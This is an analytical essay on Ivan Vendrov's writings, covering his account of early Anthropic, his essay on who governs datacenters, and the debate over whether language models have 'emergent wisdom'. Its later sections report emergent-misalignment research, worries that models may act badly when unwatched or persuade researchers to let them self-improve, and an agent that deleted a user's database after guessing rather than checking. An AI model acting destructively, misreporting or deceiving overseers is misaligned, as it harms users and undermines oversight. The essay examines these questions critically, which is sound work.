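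Research since then has found some planning inside language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before it began a second line, the model represented words that could end it, such as "rabbit", and then wrote the line to reach one of them. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. The model was planning ahead, but representing a few possible endings is much more limited than scoring thousands of candidates.

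Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes many runs of the network. Vendrov's budget applies to a single run, but a model that never searches within one run can still propose, compare and reject plans across thousands of runs. His argument is therefore less reassuring about these models than about those of 2022.

### Two comments about companies

Vendrov's forum comments from this period also show how he expected companies to behave. One concerned another writer's argument that developers would tend to settle on process-based systems, in which people check that each step makes sense instead of rewarding only the final result. Vendrov asked why developers would keep requiring every component to make sense by itself when they would be under strong pressure to optimize the whole system for its outcome. David Schneider-Joseph replied that a system optimized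 only for outcomes may misbehave in new situations, which its maintainers would want to avoid for their own sake. This self-interest gives a company reason to guard only against failures that it expects to be harmed by.

In 2019 Vendrov thought most companies would give up some short-term growth for a trusted measure of user value, but here he expected them to drop a safeguard to get a better score. The two views are compatible, but together they make it very important to choose the right measure.

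The other comment was a reply to the claim that nearly every company eventually becomes a "moral maze", a bureaucracy in which people rise by playing internal politics. Vendrov agreed in general but made an exception for companies still controlled by their founders. He thought the founders' personalities and ideological commitments were better predictors of what such companies would do than theories of bureaucracy, and gave Facebook's turn to the "metaverse" as an example. He added that a founder-controlled company was reasonably likely to be the one that deploys AGI, and a few months later he joined Anthropic, which was also controlled by its founders.

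### October 2022 to May 2023

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes what Vendrov saw at Anthropic between October 2022 and May 2023. He published the memoir on 26 October 2026, the week the company filed to sell shares to the public, according to *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Vendrov held a junior role, wrote little down at the time and reconstructed the gist of conversations from memory. He changed some personal details and favored emotionally intense moments, partly because he could share them without violating the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. The memoir is therefore good evidence of how the job felt to him, but much weaker evidence of how the company made decisions. He writes that he has very little idea what was or is happening at Anthropic overall.

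Vendrov was leaning toward accepting a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team when an Anthropic co-founder invited him to talk. Vendrov said that governments would act far too late, so any strategy had to rely on the market and civil society. The co-founder told him he was wrong, because serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder. Vendrov says this was when he decided to join Anthropic. A recruiter then asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. He agreed, unsure whether the job depended on it.

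About forty people worked at Anthropic, on two floors in San Francisco's Financial District. When someone said at lunch that they were all there because they worried about existential risk, a teammate replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things. After the company surprised its staff with a sushi chef, a co-founder wrote that this set the wrong tone and that rice and beans would have been better. An FBI agent came to warn the staff about foreign intelligence agencies.

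By November Vendrov was losing motivation. He had expected to help set the strategy for beneficial uses of the technology, but found that the company had already made most of the decisions. It was pursuing what he considered boring products, such as automated customer support, to earn revenue, raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. Roose and Newton (2026), in *Machine Gods*, remember the early company differently, as fewer than 200 people in a cramped office who treated business as an afterthought. Both descriptions could be accurate if staff cared about revenue only as a means to research, though in Vendrov's account the company was already choosing its products to earn revenue.

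He also did not see how Anthropic's alignment approach, training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, would scale. But he could not win the arguments with his colleagues, and he knew he tended to like his own grand theories too much, so he set his doubts aside. When he told his manager that he was not getting to work on the projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours to fit them in.

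The doubt he describes most fully concerns the models' character. One night he read a tweet asking why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the personality of a "traumatized bureaucrat". Vendrov thought it was obvious from inside the company that they had done so because corporate customers and governments wanted hardworking assistants that avoided risk. He wrote in his journal that he could not believe a world full of such characters would be good, but did not know why it was bad or what to do instead. In a phone call that followed, he described his fear of a totalitarian state run by AI bureaucrats and suggested building rival centers of power among them.

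This is the same problem the 2019 essay described, in a new product. A company optimizes for what its customers will pay for, which may differ from what people would endorse on reflection. The comparison also has the weakness that Shah found in 2019, since Vendrov could not name the harm. The word "traumatized" implies a claim about the inner lives of models that the memoir does not support, but the worry about one compliant character doing much of the world's work does not depend on that claim.

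In his memoir, Vendrov describes months of work on things he did not care about, for a plan he did not believe in but could not refute. He mentions no single decision or scandal that turned him against the company. Other evidence supports his picture of an anxious workplace. In July 2023, Willison (2023) quoted the journalist Kevin Roose, who had visited Anthropic and found that dread was "a dominant theme" of conversations there.

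### The companion essay

On the same day Vendrov published *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), an interpretation of these experiences subtitled "an attempt to narrativize". He writes from Alamogordo, New Mexico, near the site of Trinity, the first nuclear test. He had left the San Francisco Bay Area after two weeks back, because the mixture of fear and greed that had paralyzed him at Anthropic now seemed to be everywhere.

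Vendrov compares Anthropic's founders to the physicists who watched the Trinity test and decided it was time to get serious. In a scene he says he imagined, the founders sit in a tent at a Burning Man gathering in 2020 and conclude that nobody else can do what they have to do. In his telling, they plan to study the dangers of AI and become trusted advisers to governments and the public, and they do not want power for themselves.

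Vendrov argues that the organization they created accumulates power but has to look like "the good guys" while doing so. He does not accuse anyone of faking, and he grants that many people there sincerely pursue the good and that the company makes real sacrifices to live up to its story. But he thinks a large organization can coordinate thousands of people only around a very short message, so it ends up pursuing the socially approved appearance of good. This is a change from 2022, when he expected founders' commitments to govern what their companies did.

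The thesis is difficult to test. Restraint that requires sacrifice would normally count as evidence that a company means well, but Vendrov can explain it as necessary to keep the story intact. Only a case in which doing good and looking good clearly required different actions could distinguish the two explanations, and there is no such case in the general argument about large organizations.

In the essay, Vendrov writes that while he was at Anthropic, its policy staff explicitly aimed to be the US government's most trusted adviser on AI, in effect a "Department of AI". He regards this as a bid for a major share of an empire's power, because many of the most powerful people in Washington call themselves advisers. The co-founder's standing in Washington, which had persuaded him to join, now seemed to him part of the danger.

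For Vendrov, good means loving something specific, such as a person, a tree, a nation or a principle, and helping it flourish. He considers and rejects the possibility that good never amounts to more than seeking power while staying morally ahead of one's rivals, since anything gentler would lose. He says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all fail his test. Any institution meant to serve strangers, such as a public health agency, would find it hard to pass.

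### Anthropic's case for building

In *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak quotes the company's 2021 statement that it would do the research needed for more capable and reliable AI systems, then deploy them to benefit people. Several former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. A spokesperson, who was not responding to Vendrov, told Nolan that Anthropic wants "a race to the top on safety". The company hopes to make AI companies compete on safety by building carefully and succeeding commercially.

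By this argument, the customer support products that bored Vendrov served the mission, because Anthropic needed revenue to set an example for its rivals. The argument holds only if rivals copy the safety practices and Anthropic is willing to fall behind when safety requires it.

Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, worried about the second condition in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh believes that the company was founded sincerely and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cares deeply about the world. But people who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and Zarkesh saw that any decision that risked letting it fall behind needed a strong justification. This supports Vendrov's claim that belief in the company's goodness helps it gain power, though Zarkesh wrote a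 month after Vendrov and may have read the essay.

Some current staff also blame competition. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that after another researcher resigned in September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing capable models, said that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed and that competitive pressure kept them building. Zarkesh describes the result, a shift over several years in which Anthropic was first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see advancing the frontier as desirable.

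## Essays and conversations on institutions and AI, 2025 and 2026

Vendrov's essay *The Transformer and the Hash* (2025) is about who governs datacenters. At the end he thanks David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, whom he credits with persuading him to return to AI research. On a sleepless night in early 2023, Vendrov had thought he had left the field forever.

Programs in datacenters already determine which articles, videos and dating profiles people see, and which emails a spam filter hides from them. In 2019 Vendrov asked what such programs should aim for. Here he asks who gets to decide, which he calls the critical question of 21st-century political science.

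### Pooling information and hiding it

He builds his answer from two pieces of technology. The transformer is the neural network design behind most recent progress in AI. Older recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and carried everything forward in a single running summary, so early words tended to fade. A transformer can draw on any earlier word directly, through a mechanism called attention:

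output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v holds information from one word, and each weight w reflects how relevant that word is to the one the network is processing. The weights add up to 1. In "Maria lit the stove because she was cold", a network processing "she" might put a weight of 0.8 on "Maria" and spread the other 0.2 across the remaining words. Transformers also use skip connections, in which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use the original information.

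Vendrov sees a drive in this design to let information flow. Engineers remove whatever restricts the model, then give it more data and computing power.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size, from a password to the text of *War and Peace*, into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the number to the text. A website can therefore store the hash of a password instead of the password. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the two numbers. A thief who steals the list gets only hashes, although he can still hash common passwords and look for matches.

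This is the opposite drive, to block information. Vendrov writes that anyone can use pennies' worth of computing to build a wall that a billion-dollar datacenter cannot break. He uses the hash to stand for cryptography in general, which blurs the difference between hashing and encryption. Hashing destroys information, while encryption scrambles it so that someone with the key can recover it. People who want to keep using their data therefore need encryption.

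Vendrov argues that letting information flow has grown from an engineering principle into a political one. He says the legal system tacitly approved when some companies trained models on books from LibGen, a collection of pirated works. That claim is too strong, because in 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. His better example is a ban on state and local regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in spring 2025 before the Senate removed it.

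### Amazon's monarchy and Google's party

Vendrov describes two common ways of running a datacenter and names both after ideas from political history. He calls Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, a "libertarian-Georgist absolute monarchy". Amazon has absolute authority because it can read, change or delete anything on its machines. To make money, it lets customers run almost any program and keep secure control of their software and data, as long as they pay rent for the machines. "Georgist" refers to Henry George, a nineteenth-century economist who wanted landowners to pay the public for the value of their land. Vendrov knows that Amazon answers to shareholders and the law, but he is describing power inside the datacenter, and he notes that Louis XIV's family and friends could influence him too.

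Vendrov calls Google's model "technocratic Leninism" and thinks almost every large consumer software company has adopted it. Under this model, the company holds users' data in common. Engineers, led by a chief executive, decide what software would serve users best, and product managers act as the commissars who keep the engineers in line. Vendrov says he isn't simply condemning this, because Leninist states imposed their rule by violence, while users can switch to another service, though nearly all these companies try as hard as they can to stop them.

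The Google model fits the recommender platforms Vendrov used to study. Users have little say in values engineering because they have no authority over the software. Leaving is also harder than he suggests, at least on a social network, since people can't take their friends with them.

Amazon's model offers more freedom, but mostly to companies. The two models are often layers of the same service. Netflix, for example, runs on Amazon's servers and has secure property rights there, while its viewers are under the Leninist model and get only what Netflix allows them.

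### A digital Switzerland

Vendrov's alternative starts from the claim that the power to use violence grows roughly in line with the number of people a ruler commands, so small groups lose to large ones over time. The exceptions are places that are hard to invade, such as Switzerland or England before its empire. He borrows this point from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who thinks people flourish where trade is easy and invasion is difficult. Encryption could protect data in the same way, because encrypting it takes little computation and decrypting it without the key takes an astronomical amount.

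Encrypted data is normally useless to a program until somebody unlocks it, and at that point the datacenter's owner could read it. Vendrov's solution is the trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a processor. It typically works like this:

1. The chip loads the user's program into the sealed area and computes a hash of it.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
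3. The user checks the signature, and checks that the hash matches the program they meant to run.
4. The user sends encrypted data that only the sealed program can unlock. The program does its work and sends back an encrypted result.

With this arrangement, a person could run a ranking program they chose over years of viewing history without the video service reading any of it. Vendrov thinks such hardware could take most of the sovereignty away from datacenter owners while users still benefit from sharing the owners' machines. He says nobody has really succeeded at this on a large scale.

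Vendrov grants that the datacenter's owner can still refuse to run someone's code, and can also install a physical backdoor. The comparison with Switzerland fails here because users rent their defenses from the company they want protection from, and Switzerland's invaders did not own the Alps. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Vendrov proposes applying older safeguards to the datacenter, including contract law, a press that listens to whistleblowers, and rules about who may enter the building and how they are vetted. He expects a coup from inside the datacenters to become the greatest threat to free societies.

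Even a perfect version would solve only part of the problem he set out in 2019. Encryption protects a person's ability to choose, but they may still regret their choice a month later. It also requires more of users than the recommender controls that most of them already ignore.

### Between the transformer and the hash

Vendrov wondered whether there could be a "smart membrane", something between complete openness and complete secrecy, and asked readers to contact him if they had seen one. One reader suggested searching by embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a text near others with a similar meaning, much as Vendrov's first paper placed captions and images in a shared space. Under this proposal, people on a social network could find others' posts only by searching with their own. Someone who had written about losing a parent would find others who had too, but a passing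 stranger would find very little.

This idea is attractive for recommenders because people would say what they want by writing something they mean. But it offers weak protection against intruders, who can generate a post on any subject. Researchers have also reconstructed short passages almost word for word from their embeddings. Whoever runs the search also holds all the posts, so users would still need sealed hardware.

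Another reader pointed to Seb Krier's proposal for personal AI agents that bargain with one another on their owners' behalf. If bargaining became easy enough, people could directly settle many conflicts that they now leave to companies or governments.

Vendrov ends with two stranger schemes, one of which is Mark Miller and Eric Drexler's proposal to run a datacenter as a market, where programs pay for the computing they use and charge each other for services. Vendrov thinks this could be a safer path to AGI than giant models nobody understands, because a market would reward small, reusable programs that people can inspect. He would like to see a well-funded lab try it, but says he doesn't like markets enough to do it himself. He is betting instead on what he calls the organic alignment approach of labs such as Softmax.

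Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, proposed giving every person enough computing power for a private simulated universe where they can have anything they want. People would then not have to settle whose values prevail in a shared world. Vendrov considers this the most technically compelling plan for world peace ever published, but expects it to fail because someone must control the physical machines and people will fight over them. He says everyone would prefer their own universe almost by definition. That is true of what people want, but much less obviously true of what they would endorse on reflection. His 2019 essay objected to recommenders that give people everything they click on, which are already small versions of such a universe.

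### Beliefs that reflection might spoil

Vendrov's standard assumes that people judge better with more information and more time. His essay *Unbendable Arm as Test Case for Religious Belief* describes an exercise that challenges this assumption. One person tries to bend another's arm while the second person imagines a beam of light or a jet of water running through it. At least for Vendrov, this made the arm harder to bend, although nothing was running through it. He suggests that some religious beliefs work the same way, so believing in heaven might help a society flourish without creating a heaven.

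A reader tried the exercise and apparently found that the beam made no difference. Vendrov replied that people vary, and that the image had probably helped him because he took his instructions to mean tensing the arm. Another objection was that a person can picture the beam while knowing it is imaginary. Vendrov accepted this for the arm but was less sure about belief in a loving God. Some beliefs might help only while people don't notice they are imagining things.

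If such beliefs exist, reflecting on them could destroy the benefit people were trying to judge. A recommender that served only what people endorse on reflection would steer them away from comforts that had been doing them good. This resembles Rohin Shah's dull, virtuous feed, except that here people would be worse off because they knew the facts.

Reflection may also fail to settle on a single answer. Vendrov says he often resolves inner conflicts by rolling dice, a habit he took from the novel *The Dice Man*, and that the result feels fair and fully endorsed. He connects this with a theory by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose comment also inspired *The Transformer and the Hash*. Ngo thinks that when negotiation between competing goals fails or takes too much effort, choosing one goal at random and letting it determine the decision has special advantages.

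Economists call this rule random dictatorship. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, it is the only rule that never rewards anyone for lying about their preferences and never picks an option that everybody likes less than another. Unlike the welfare functions in the 2022 synthesis, it does not require measuring how much each person wants something. The drawback is that if one person in a hundred holds an extreme view, that view decides the outcome 1% of the time, which is alarming for governing a datacenter, though tolerable for choosing a film.

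### Dalrymple's change of mind

In 2026 Vendrov turned to the possibility that language models themselves might have good judgment. He recorded conversations with David Dalrymple, and then with Gabriel Alfour and Ngo, about "emergent wisdom", meaning wisdom that nobody specifically designed into a model.

Dalrymple, better known as Davidad, is an AI safety researcher who once planned to make AI safe using a formal model of the entire world. Vendrov thinks Dalrymple understands the existential risks better than almost anyone. In January 2026 Dalrymple and Alfour published *Dialogue*, subtitled "Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?" A natural abstraction is a concept, perhaps like "tree", that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world is arranged. Dalrymple argued that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models had gone from merely mirroring human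 values to grasping what it means to be good.

Until about 2012, Vendrov believed that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at morality. Then AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level without acquiring any human values, and he concluded that a machine could be highly capable without being good. He still thinks this is possible, but he now says that in practice the most efficient way to become good at strategy is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. For example, a program would struggle to plan a business deal without the concept of a promise, which it doesn't need to master Go.

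In *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an interview on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple says he changed his mind after finding in 2025 that successive models had begun to answer his "wisdom probes" well. His estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen to 5%. He also expects good AIs to band together against bad ones, because good AIs would all be good in the same way, whereas rogue AIs would differ from one another. He wants developers to design AIs to cultivate wisdom and a widening scope of care, and increasingly to let AIs design their successors with the same aim. The Cognitive Revolution reports that he calls this approach "Bodhitropic Alignment".

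Part of his explanation comes from research on emergent misalignment. Researchers found in 2025 that when they trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, it also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The kinds of bad behavior seemed to be connected inside the network. If good behavior is connected in the same way, training a model to be honest and considerate in some situations should make it behave better in others.

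The same experiments are also evidence against his view. A small amount of narrow training made a model's behavior broadly worse, so good character may be widespread in a model without being stable. His argument about coalitions also has a gap, since rogue systems with different goals could still cooperate for a while, as wartime allies do.

Vendrov's own definition of good is loving something specific and helping it flourish. Two people who are good by this definition may love rival nations or want different things for the same forest, so good AIs may not agree either.

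### Vendrov's dilemma

On the forum LessWrong, Vendrov wrote that if Dalrymple were right, technical alignment would be basically solved, alignment researchers could go home, and the remaining work would be to scale up the good models, help them coordinate and hold back the bad ones. If Dalrymple were wrong, Vendrov wrote, then language models had persuaded one of the field's most careful thinkers that it would be safe to let them improve themselves, which would bode very poorly.

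Vendrov soon warned readers that Dalrymple would not consider his summary fair, and added Dalrymple's own words to the post. He also qualified the conclusion, saying that in practice he expects no conclusive evidence for either possibility, so researchers have to take both seriously and keep working. He still found it very surprising that the field had ended up in this position.

There are more than two possibilities, though. Dalrymple could be wrong without any model having deceived him, because a system trained on thoughtful people's writing will produce thoughtful sentences whether or not it has any aims. A model could also be good today and stop being good as it became more capable. One commenter compared confidence in current models to evolution congratulating itself on a well-behaved hindbrain just before the prefrontal cortex appeared.

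Another commenter defended Dalrymple's idea as meaningful by citing Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on the foundations of ethics. Dai describes a view that there are facts about what everyone should value, and that most intelligent beings can discover them. In one version of this view, the part of the mind that cares about those facts does not fully control what the being does. A model like that could know what is good and pass all of Dalrymple's probes, but still act badly.

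### Telling wisdom from fluency

Vendrov says Dalrymple reached his view mostly by talking to models for thousands of hours. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher known for long experiments with language models, came to a similar conclusion in a similar way. Both believe that existing benchmarks don't capture goodness well and that people have to experience it through conversation.

The difficulty is that a wise model and a fluent one may say the same things. The odds that a model is wise, after it gives a good answer, depend on how much likelier that answer was from a wise model:

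new odds = old odds × P(good answer if wise) ÷ P(good answer if merely fluent)

Suppose a wise model would give a good answer 90% of the time and a merely fluent model 80% of the time (these numbers are invented). Each good answer then multiplies the odds that the model is wise by 1.125 (0.9 ÷ 0.8). Ten independent good answers would multiply them by about 3.2, which is modest but useful. But answers from one model are not independent. A model that can imitate wisdom convincingly in one conversation can probably do so in the next, so a thousand hours of talk may add little evidence beyond the first ten.

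In the replies to Vendrov, people disagreed about a comment that an AI agent run by Janus had submitted to LessWrong. The comment reported experiments on another copy of the agent's own model. Janus vouched for it and called its findings relevant and probably new. A moderator thought it resembled the material about AI consciousness that the site rejects about twenty times a day, and worried that talking to models had warped Janus's judgment. A third person found the comment interesting but said it might be nothing special, and would not have trusted its results without checking them. The moderator said they might be missing something and had not checked whether the agent really ran the experiments.

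Several commenters asked for evidence that an outsider could judge. One wanted to see great art, software or ideas from the people who claim a special understanding of language models, and had found none. Another asked whether Dalrymple's theory implied that the best models should already be better than people at moral philosophy. This is a good question, since philosophers could judge the arguments without knowing who wrote them. But such a test would measure understanding, and a model that reasons well about ethics may still behave badly when nobody is watching.

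A defender of Janus replied that Janus and others had learned why models fail for some people. The defender said that users who are hostile to a model get worse work from it. That claim is easy to test by giving a model the same tasks in friendly and hostile language and comparing the results. The defender's example was a post speculating that Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted a user's database on purpose because it was angry and hurt. The agent itself wrote afterward that it had guessed instead of checking. Neither the post's speculation nor the agent's later explanation is good evidence of a motive.

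Alfour disagreed sharply with Dalrymple in their *Dialogue*. They aimed to make their disagreement more precise rather than resolve it, and hoped to finish with a list of predictions, thought experiments and concrete scenarios on which they differed. If a claim that something is good doesn't produce such a list, it is very hard to tell whether the claim expresses anything more than admiration.

All this complicates the 2021 proposal by Vendrov and his coauthors that recommenders learn from deliberative judgments. Dalrymple's verdict on the models is about as informed and considered as a verdict can be, but he formed it in conversation with those same models, which learned partly from what people approve of. A model also influenced the podcast interview, because the host had asked Claude Fable 5 what it would most want to ask Dalrymple and drew on its answers.

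Some of the commenters worried more about staff at AI companies. These staff talk all day to models that may be more persuasive than the public versions, and so do their colleagues. In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon had feared that friendly recommenders would make the public too trusting of AI, but the people at risk here include those whose job is to check it.

Vendrov suggests, as does Dalrymple, keeping a reserve of safety researchers who never talk to models. Their judgment would be independent, but they would lack the long conversations that Dalrymple and Janus consider the only way to recognize goodness in a machine.
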